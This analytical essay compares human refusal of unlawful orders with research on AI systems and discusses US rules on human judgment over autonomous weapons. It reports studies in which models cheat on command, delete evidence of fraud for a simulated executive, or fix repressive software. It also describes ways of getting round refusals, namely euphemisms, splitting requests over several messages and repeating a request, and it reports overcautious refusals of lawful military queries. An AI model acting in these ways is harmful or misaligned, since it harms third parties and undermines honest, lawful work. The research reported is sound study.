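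The case for the administration is also stronger here than in Seoul. A Treasury secretary may decide who works on the department's computers, and giving someone access is not in itself an order to stop payments. Lebryk had a stronger argument about the payments, because the law makes the certifying agency responsible for their legality. After an official failed to keep the system closed, outsiders could still get it partly closed again. Nineteen states sued, and the judge intervened mainly because the access threatened the privacy of millions of people.

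### What research on defections has found

Most quantitative work on whether refusals change outcomes starts from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). *Why Civil Resistance Works* compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its main goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to make security forces defect, and those that did were far more likely to succeed.

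They count as defection only a large-scale, systematic breakdown in how the security forces carry out orders, so individual refusals such as Xu's, or one colonel's at an airspace desk, would not qualify. The study therefore supports the claim that governments fall when much of the army stops obeying, but it offers little evidence on whether a single conscientious officer makes a difference.

Soldiers may also defect because a government is already falling. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on worldwide data on coup attempts and a close study of ten in Ghana. It argues that officers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting one another. If so, defections are partly a result of success, and the correlation between defection and success exaggerates how much refusal achieves. Statistical controls for a government's strength help only a little,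 since researchers cannot easily measure what soldiers expected at the time.

Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the campaign data omitted many cases and counted campaigns with riots as nonviolent. When he separated campaigns with unarmed violence from wholly peaceful ones, the peaceful ones no longer had a clear advantage. This weakens the case for strict nonviolence more than it weakens the finding about defections. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, although violent ones had succeeded even less often. Governments may have learned to keep their forces loyal.

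Famous refusals also cannot show how often people refuse, because people remember the dramatic cases. A general's trial leaves a record, but a clerk who quietly loses a file does not, and neither do most of the people who carry out an unlawful order without anyone objecting. Even in Seoul, where investigators have reconstructed the night almost minute by minute, the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote both to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, and did not try to say which mattered more.

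### Law, conscience and doubt about who would win

| Who refused | Main reason given | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Korean airspace officer | No clear purpose for the flight | Delayed it by 40 minutes |
| Korean military lawyers | The constitution and the Martial Law Act | One corps sent no troops |
| Colonel Cho | A feeling that it was wrong | His soldiers removed no members |
| Brazil's army chief | Criminal liability, and poor prospects | The plan lost the army's support |
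| General Xu | The protests needed a political solution | Other officers carried it out |
| Richardson and Ruckelshaus | A regulation and a promise to the Senate | Bork carried it out the same day |
| Justice Department leaders in 2021 | No evidence of decisive fraud | Trump dropped the plan |
| Lebryk | No authority to stop certified payments | His superiors went around him |

The people who refused cited the law as at least part of their reason in half of these cases, or slightly more if the flight rule counts as law. But people explain themselves afterward, often to investigators, and have good reason to give a respectable motive. Cho's admission that he did not know the law is more credible because it did not help him. Freire Gomes may have cared about the constitution, his own liability and his chances of success, and no record can show what he would have done if a coup had looked easy.

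Laws that protect the person who refuses explain much less. None of these people seems to have refused because a statute guaranteed their job or freedom, and Lebryk's tenure did not keep him in charge. But these episodes may understate the effect of such laws, because an official with a secure job can say no in a routine meeting, and if the superior gives up, historians have no crisis to study.

Legal protection has a clearer role in reporting. Goodwin and Salem credit a career official's disclosure with drawing attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to the president's impeachment in 2019. The official used a complaint procedure Congress had created for intelligence employees, and the inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent. The White House released the aid about a month after the official filed the complaint,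 when congressional committees were already investigating. The procedure gave Congress a formal reason to demand answers without requiring the official to defy anyone.

Conscience, professional habit and doubt about the outcome therefore probably explain more of the open refusals than legal protection does. Law still gave people a reason to refuse that others could accept, and it put some of them in positions where a plan needed their approval. The airspace officer was in such a position because the rules required a person to clear each flight. A system that only checked whether a request came from an authorised commander could have let the helicopters through on their first request, at 10:46 p.m.

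## Surveys of soldiers and tests of AI systems

Historical episodes show that some soldiers and officials refuse orders, but not how many would. Some researchers have tried to find out by asking soldiers, and others have given people and AI systems the same improper instructions to see who carries them out. Many soldiers say they would obey even plainly illegal orders. Whether an AI system complies depends heavily on the model and on how openly the order states its purpose.

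### What soldiers say they would do

The political scientist Charli Carpenter's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members in June 2025, while National Guard soldiers and Marines were in Los Angeles. The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025) reports that 9 percent said they would "obey any order". Another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) counts the remaining 80 percent as understanding their duty to disobey illegal orders.

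The survey also asked troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words. About a quarter wrote about orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and just over 40 percent gave examples, most often of harming civilians. More appealed to international law than to American law. Some no longer trusted American law as a guide, and one wrote that "the new laws will allow it".

Far fewer, between a third and a half, said they would disobey a specific order to torture prisoners, use a nuclear weapon on a city, or kill civilians by shooting or starving them. The law requires every soldier to refuse such orders. Fewer still might refuse an order to detain peaceful protesters, which is less obviously illegal, although some soldiers may be more reluctant to act against fellow Americans.

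Thinking about the law beforehand had modest effects on troops' answers. Of those who got the question about the nuclear bomb first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had already answered questions about manifestly unlawful orders. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law takes almost no effort to give, and it raised troops' willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

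*Protecting the Integrity of the National Guard* (Finkelstein 2025) describes a much smaller survey about the use of troops at home. This pilot study asked 30 cadets in ROTC, a programme that trains officers at American universities, how accurate it was to say that US law prohibits a president from using the military as a domestic police force. Of the answers, 38.5 percent were "very accurate" and 30.8 percent were "somewhat accurate". These percentages match ten and eight cadets out of 26, so four probably skipped the question. Finkelstein accepts that the sample is too small to prove anything. The cadets who chose "somewhat accurate" may also have known the law best, because the Posse Comitatus Act has many exceptions.

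Finkelstein suspects that soldiers' training has done more than the threat of prosecution to keep the armed forces out of policing. This fits the fact that almost no one has been prosecuted under the Act. If the limit depends mainly on what officers learn to think of as their job, an automated force would have that limit only if someone built it in.

### The gap between saying and doing

Whether troops would actually disobey is "a murkier question", Carpenter says in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Experiments on civilians suggest that people overestimate their own resistance. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment in which a researcher asked 149 students to help recruit friends for a plainly harmful study. About 77 percent complied, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported the researcher to an ethics committee. When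 the psychologists described the situation to 138 other students, only 4 percent expected to comply and 65 percent expected to report it.

Most of the soldiers in Carpenter's survey who were asked the nuclear question first said they would obey, so they were not simply giving the answer that outsiders would admire. But obedience may be the respectable answer in an army, and a few who said they would obey might hesitate with real people in front of them. Others planned to evade the order by, for example, creating a diversion or "becoming violently ill", which a commander might never recognise as refusal.

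A survey also questions each soldier alone, whereas a real order goes to a unit. The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose work The Conversation cites, studied real cases and found that when some troops disobey, others find the courage more easily. Refusal could therefore be rarer than the survey suggests until one soldier refuses, and then spread quickly. The law may depend less on the average soldier than on each unit having a few people who would refuse first.

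### The same dishonest instructions for people and machines

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models directly. In the main task, participants reported ten die rolls. Each report paid one cent per spot, so reporting ten sixes paid the most. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls, and the researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to a language model. Those 975 people could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

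A second task imitated tax evasion. Participants earned income by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35 percent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. As in the first task, some wrote instructions and others carried them out.

People and models differed most when an instruction asked for full cheating, meaning all sixes or no declared income. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of these instructions. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. The gap remained when the researchers gave the models the instructions written for people and gave people those written for machines, so the wording did not cause it.

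In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent. Köbis and colleagues then tested three warnings: a general reminder about dishonesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting them. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request.

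That exception offers little protection, because a boss who wants the cheating done is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it. The warnings worked better in the tax task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar offence than misreporting dice rolls.

Newer models have since replaced all four. Anthropic's 2026 simulations of misconduct by AI models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But anyone can still run Llama 3.3, because Meta published its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used Llama 3.3 to help write test questions. An old model's refusal rate still matters if an agency can choose to keep using the model.

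The study also reports a finding that does not depend on language models. In two experiments with about 1,400 people, 95 percent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 percent when people had to write explicit rules for a simple program, and to about half when they chose examples to train it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose honesty. Similarly, a minister might find it easier to tell a system to minimise unrest than to tell a colonel to arrest the opposition's organisers.

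### How current models respond to repressive requests

The newer models do much better when a request is openly repressive. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 requests based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a surveillance system to disrupt protests. Other AI models scored the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

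If these results hold up, the best models may refuse a plainly worded order more reliably than soldiers say they would. The comparison is loose because Hall gave the models no official role and some requests concerned companies rather than governments. The requests were also authoritarian but not always illegal, since drafting a law that weakens the courts can be a step towards dictatorship without being a crime.

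Models refuse far less often when a request is less obviously sinister. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help in shifting power, none of which specified illegal means. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user gained power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of those in which somebody lost power but the user gained none, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user took power from somebody else. They refused 13.8 percent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a whole society.

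Requests set in government also met more refusals than average. These models seem to respond to how much power is at stake, which is encouraging, but the amount of power at stake does not determine whether a request is legal. A model that declined to help an opposition party win an election would be obstructing democracy. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models also refuse to help people evade rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Such a model might refuse to help a president detain protesters and also refuse to help the protesters get away.

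*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI models acting as agents. A simulated chief executive told each model to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime, and the scenario was run ten times per model. Most of the models usually complied. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 complied every time, DeepSeek v3.2 nine times, and Grok 4 five times. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 always refused. Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities, which was the closest any model came to whistleblowing in any of these tests.

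### Whether refusal survives a change of wording

The models in Hall's test complied more often when the requests used euphemisms. When requests were spread over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted all of them, but Grok's resistance collapsed and DeepSeek complied with every request. Supporting documents weakened Claude's resistance somewhat but didn't affect GPT-5.4's.

When Hall asked for small, routine changes to software whose repressive purpose was obvious from the surrounding code, all five models nearly always made them. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 once flagged a serious concern but did the work anyway, and another time refused to improve a tool for targeting dissidents. This is probably the most relevant of the results, because government software staff spend much more time fixing bugs than responding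 to proposals to set up a dictatorship. However, no human programmers took the same test, and people who maintain such systems may not ask what the software is for either.

A reply can also include a refusal and still give the help requested. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a response that began by declining to help suppress dissidents and then explained how a system for doing so would work. Compliance was lowest in the paper's disinformation and censorship category, at 44.4 percent of 18 prompts. *Lumen-bench* (2026) scores AI agents only on what they do with their tools, not on the text of their replies, because an agent can apologise while adding a protester's name to a list.

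The organisation that deploys a model can also change its behaviour. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian instruction from the operator greatly increased authoritarian tendencies in the answers of 15 out of 17 models. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, put twelve models in the role of a company's purchasing assistant. Demands from managers, financial incentives and news of what others had got away with each caused many violations, even though the system prompt contained the rule. Telling a model the penalty for a violation could increase violations, because the model then weighed the fine against the gain. Describing a penalty to a model therefore seems a poor substitute for an official's fear of prison.

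Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably make it more likely to refuse. *TenetBench* (2026), which tests models against Russian codes of professional ethics, found that reasoning turned some refusals into compliance in two models, often with a warning attached. Martorell and colleagues switched reasoning off in their main test. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on lowered the refusal rate on average, though some of the lost refusals may have been mistakes, since the requests involved no illegal means.

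Unnecessary refusal is a more serious problem in military tests. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on questions about military rules and counts every refusal as a failure, because all the questions are valid under military doctrine. Some models refused when questions used ordinary military terms such as "engage". A soldier who refused lawful orders over such terms would face a court-martial, so an army has good reason to want to eliminate these refusals.

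*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* pursues that aim with 1,047 realistic queries that models were likely to refuse. The researchers removed queries about illegal activities, which makes sense if the goal is to stop models from refusing legitimate work. But a low refusal rate on the remaining queries cannot show whether a modified model would still refuse an unlawful order. Hall likewise points out that tests of public models cannot show what someone with special access, in government or at an AI company, could make a model do.

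### Teams in which nobody is responsible

An office would probably use a team of AI agents rather than one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed the project and eight wrote code. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95 percent of cases and kept the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between meeting the cost limit and saving more lives.

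The teams made the more dangerous choice. When a team of agents running Anthropic's Mythos Preview built software to detect sepsis, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when a single agent running the same model built it. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Tests on a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

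Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it once they had noticed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had been given the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The link was weaker for the news task.

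Letting the agents chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and had authority to change anyone's work. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect in a further test on consulting proposals, some of which were for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate public feeling before an election. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

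The division of labour in these experiments resembles the one in the detention example, although nobody gave an unlawful order. One agent could compile the names, another could book the vans and a third could draft the paperwork, each doing an ordinary task well. People in offices also leave problems to colleagues. The agent responsible for safety has roughly the same role as the South Korean military lawyers who objected to orders in 2024. A government that did not want such objections could leave that agent out of the team.

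### From the laboratory to a chain of command

The experiment by Köbis and colleagues involved strangers and payments of only cents, and nobody was punished for refusing. Soldiers who refuse risk prison, so they may refuse less often than the participants did. But shooting somebody troubles people far more than misreporting a die roll, which would make soldiers refuse more often. The study doesn't show which effect is larger. It does support the narrower claim that, given the same instruction and the same small reward for obeying, people acted on scruples that those four models mostly lacked.

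Rank may affect models as well. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents playing a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests from a superior. But its examples include a request for a dirty joke, so it is weak evidence about serious crimes. *PAVE* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models with human personas repeated the pattern of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, giving a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks on an authority's instructions. By contrast, Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the request came from another AI agent instead of a person. This could slow an order passed down a chain of machines, unless the agent passing it on claims to be human.

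Choosing subordinates matters at least as much as persuading them. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Replacing a general with a more compliant one attracts attention, whereas changing an AI supplier may look like ordinary purchasing. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that by July 2026 the leaderboard for Hall's test showed resistance rates of 53.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.7 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two scored equally on a benchmark of programming ability, so an official could have chosen the more obedient model without accepting worse code.

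If a model refuses only some of the time, a user can also repeat the request until it complies. If Grok 4 complies with an illegal instruction half the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries three times has an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A human clerk would remember the first two requests and might tell someone about them.

The example of one model filling 20 posts assumed that all the copies would answer alike. In *I must delete the evidence*, several models did give the same answer in all ten runs, either complying or refusing each time. Ten runs are too few to be sure, since a model that refused a quarter of the time would still comply in all ten about once in 18 sets of ten. But the pattern is plausible, and a wording that gets one copy to comply will probably work on many. A developer could also improve the model in every post at once by teaching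 it to recognise repressive code, while an army has to train each recruit.

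## Proposals to require a human decision

The law can require a person to make the final decision even if machines do most of the work. Most American rules and bills of this kind concern weapons and were written mainly to stop them from attacking the wrong targets. An unlawful order creates a different problem, because the weapon may attack exactly the people its commander chose.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

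The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

The directive does not require anyone to approve each attack. It permits autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Deciding to activate one in a particular place for a particular time may be enough judgment to satisfy the directive. The directive does not require an operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in June 2026 that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop".

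Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires several people to agree before the Pentagon acquires most autonomous weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research must approve development, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews if there is an "urgent military need". Congress has drafted a provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that sets notification requirements for such waivers. The reviews cover the weapon but not each use of it, so once it is in service, one commander can send it out repeatedly.

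The directive also treats obedience to the commander as the measure of success. A weapon must carry out attacks "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and an "unintended engagement" is mainly one against people or objects they did not mean to attack. By that standard, if a general deliberately sends armed robots against peaceful protesters, the robots are working as designed. The general would still be breaking the law, and the directive tells commanders to follow the law of war. Lawyers must also check each weapon against domestic and international law, but they do this when the Pentagon buys or modifies it, long before anyone gives the order.

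The directive excludes unarmed machines and software that is not part of a weapon, so much of the detention example falls outside it. The Army's patrol system would be exempt if it only followed people and blocked their way, and so would the program that compiled the list of names. Arming the robots would bring them under the directive, but perhaps not under senior review. A weapon counts as "semi-autonomous", and does not need that review, if an operator selects a "specific target group" for it. The directive's examples of such groups are formations of aircraft, tanks and ships, but a government lawyer could argue that the crowd in one square also qualifies.

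The Pentagon does not always closely follow its own policies on military AI. Officials acknowledged this about some AI weapons and other projects in an October GAO report, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to make it and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

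The memorandum does not mention human judgment. It calls for AI that is reliable, steerable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or block its use. A few months earlier, Anthropic had refused to allow some military uses of its models, and this clause would make it harder for any supplier to do the same.

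The memorandum's definition of the chain of command could help somebody who wants to refuse an order. It describes the chain as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", so an unlawful order arguably does not come from the chain of command. But the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so the argument would work only on a superior who was willing to listen.

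A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite, including that it could limit human judgment over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who had led the Pentagon's previous update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He is probably right, since commanders want weapons that hit their targets, but reliable weapons would also help a commander carry out an illegal plan. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the requirement for a human decision into law.

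No new version of the directive appeared to be public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, and the memorandum also provided for a classified annex. In July, while the rewrite was pending, Tan (2026) argued for tightening the existing definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

### What Congress might add

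A statute would be harder to change than a directive. On 4 June, the day before Trump's order, Senator Mark Kelly, who had appeared in the 2025 video about illegal orders, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which it defines as the ability to understand the weapon's situation, supervise or stop the weapon, and ensure that it complies with the law.

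The last part of that definition comes closest to protecting refusal, since a person who must be able to ensure compliance needs some way to stop an illegal attack. The detailed requirements are weaker, because operators must be able to supervise and intervene only "when appropriate given system design" and only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could therefore build a weapon that nobody can recall and argue that a recall function was not appropriate given its design.

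Kelly's bill would let operators report problems "without fear of reprisal", but only problems with a weapon's reliability or its controls. An operator who reported an illegal order to use a working weapon would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. The bill would also create a database of incidents, including cases in which a weapon chose targets "inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement". An illegal attack that the commander intended would therefore belong in the database if it broke the rules of engagement, which the military itself issues. The bill would also require records of how the weapon selected targets and what its operators did, and these could help investigators.

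The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's bill into its version of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the text mostly follows another Democratic bill, by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee's text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and it also uses Kelly's phrase about ultimate responsibility. It would write the directive's review process into law. The Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration is asking Congress to cut by two-thirds, would have to check the weapons.

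The House Armed Services Committee's shorter version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets the Pentagon decide how to resolve most of them.

| Text | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The 2023 version is the latest known |
| Kelly's bill | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Introduced in June; the Senate defence bill includes much of it |
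| Senate defence bill | Both phrases, and a ban on some uses of AI | Approved by the committee; not law |
| House defence bill | The Pentagon must update its directive | Approved by the committee; not law |

Congress was still deciding what to include in the final defence bill at the start of December, according to The Washington Sun.

The Senate version also forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Existing policy may already cover this. In its defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework went further and banned agencies from removing people from that process, but NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind the framework, along with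 its "associated guidance".

The older wording protects officers' ability to refuse better than the Senate's does. The Senate's ban on letting AI decide to launch would still allow a president to make the decision and have machines carry it out, with no officer in between who could refuse. The older wording keeps those officers in place by requiring human action "in execution" of the decision.

Less prominent parts of the Senate bill may protect refusal better than its rules on weapons. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress and the officer concerned why it has delayed a promotion, and would require a study of whistleblower protection in the department. South Korean prosecutors allege that a military chief blocked the promotion of generals who opposed martial law. A defense secretary who had to explain such delays to Congress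 would find it harder to block promotions quietly.

### Why one willing commander is enough

A human judgment requirement keeps a person between the order and the attack, but a leader may be able to choose that person. If a colonel refuses to activate a weapon that needs only one approval, the general can ask other officers, and the attack goes ahead if any of them agrees. When an operation needs hundreds of soldiers, their commander has to persuade or coerce nearly all of them, and replacing those who refuse takes time.

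Suppose ten conscientious officers are qualified to activate an armed system. Each has a 10 percent chance of approving a particular unlawful order. Each has a 95 percent chance of approving a lawful order in time, allowing for absences and honest mistakes. The table assumes that they decide independently.

| Who must approve | Chance an unlawful order goes ahead | Chance a lawful order goes ahead |
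|---|---|---|
| One named officer, with no substitute | 10% | 95% |
| Any one of the ten | 65% | Over 99% |
| Any three of the ten | 7% | Over 99% |
| Three named officers, with no substitutes | 0.1% | 86% |
| Three loyalists, each 80% likely to approve an unlawful order | 51% | 86% |

The directive and the bills don't stop a leader from searching for a willing officer, so they allow the 65 percent case. Requiring approval from any three of the ten officers lowers the risk to 7 percent and hardly ever blocks a lawful order. Requiring approval from three named officers blocks nearly every unlawful order, but also blocks about one lawful order in seven. The last row shows how much depends on who appoints the approvers. Officers also influence one another, so the real differences would be smaller than those in the table.

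Approval can also become routine. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS. One person approving them all around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes, though planners had probably studied some of the targets beforehand. Early in the same war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An approver who saw only that listing would have had no reason to refuse.

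Adding approvers may not solve this problem. Three officers looking at the same wrong label may all approve, each assuming that the others have checked it. Their agreement means more if each has separate information, or has to record a reason before seeing what the others decided.

### Requiring several people to agree

Nuclear forces already require more than one person to act. Two officers in an American missile launch centre must turn their keys together, so that one disturbed or disloyal officer cannot launch alone. But they have to verify only that the president's order is authentic, and they are not entitled to question it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for this job, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

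An incident aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 shows what a second person's judgment can add. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine to the surface. Its captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be aboard, is said to have calmed him. Accounts differ on how close the crew came to firing and whether the captain formally needed Arkhipov's consent.

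In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed a legal check on a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would have to certify that the order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was legal. A response to an enemy attack would not need the extra step, because there might be no time for it. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, which weakens the check. When two officials refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, Nixon turned to a third, who did it.

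The same idea could apply to armed machines, and perhaps to unarmed ones used against civilians. Lawmakers could require several officers to approve an operation before it starts, then let the machines work within agreed limits of place, time and force. This would be much faster than approving every stop or shot. At least one approver would have to come from outside the commander's chain of command, and none could be punishable for refusing. The system would have to check for the approvals. In Seoul in 2024, troops moved even though the martial law declaration lacked the ministers' signatures that the constitution required. Software that stays locked until it receives three valid approvals would be harder to bypass than a signature requirement, unless the commander also controls the engineers who can unlock it.

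Such a rule would restore only part of what automation removes. With three approvers instead of the 200 people in the earlier round-up, fewer people would see something illegal and report it. But ordinary soldiers carry out many orders without a real choice. Three people with a clear right to refuse and time to think might stop an unlawful operation more often than a large group of anxious subordinates would.

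### Giving soldiers more room to refuse

Another approach is to change the law on obedience. Under present law, soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, but they refuse less obviously unlawful ones at their own risk. In 2025 Dan Maurer, a law professor and former Army lawyer, proposed a statute that would create a limited "duty to defy".

A limited duty answers the main objection to the 2025 video, which told troops that they could refuse illegal orders but did not identify any such orders. The duty would be most useful if Congress described the forbidden orders in advance, in terms a sergeant could recognise. A rule against removing legislators from their chamber, or against keeping troops at a polling place, needs much less interpretation than a rule against obeying unconstitutional orders. However, a president's lawyers could design an order that just avoids the list, and soldiers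 might then feel safer obeying it than they do now.

*Reforming Military Obedience*, Nohle's 2026 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, addresses the larger problem of the lack of protection for soldiers who object to a whole war or deployment. Such reform would help a soldier in Michael New's position, but it would require more judgment from soldiers than a short list would. Whether a war is legal may depend on secret intelligence or on a disputed reading of the UN Charter. Letting soldiers step aside while a court or another independent body considers the war's legality would be safer than letting each soldier decide it.

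Either reform would do more under partial automation than under full automation. If a dozen soldiers supervise the patrol system, a clearer duty applies to all of them, and each refusal matters more than it would in a large force. If nobody supervises it, the duty applies only to whoever gives the order. A wider right to refuse therefore works best alongside a rule requiring several approvals, which keeps people in positions where they can use that right.

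### Discipline, delay and rivals

The first military objection to these proposals concerns discipline. Troops in danger have to trust that the unit beside them will follow its commander's orders, and a broad right to refuse could lead soldiers to dispute orders during a battle. This is a serious objection to letting soldiers reject whole wars, but it applies less to requiring several people to authorise an action. An officer who withholds a consent that the rules require has not disobeyed anyone, just as a legislator who votes against a bill has not broken the law.

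Delay is a stronger objection in some situations than in others. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the directive already exempts supervised defences against such attacks from senior review if they target objects and not people. Arresting several hundred protesters takes hours of preparation, so three officers have time to read the order. Cases in between, such as a strike on a moving target, are harder. An emergency exception would help, but a government planning something illegal is also likely to call it an emergency. Requiring officials to report each use of the exception promptly to the legislature would at least make such misuse riskier.

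Commanders also fear fighting rivals who have no such rules. NSPM-11 accuses competitors of using autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries develop. In a war, an army that has to wait for three approvals could lose to one that needs none. But this is a weak reason for leaving approvals out of domestic operations, such as detaining Americans in an American city, because those don't involve competing with a foreign army.

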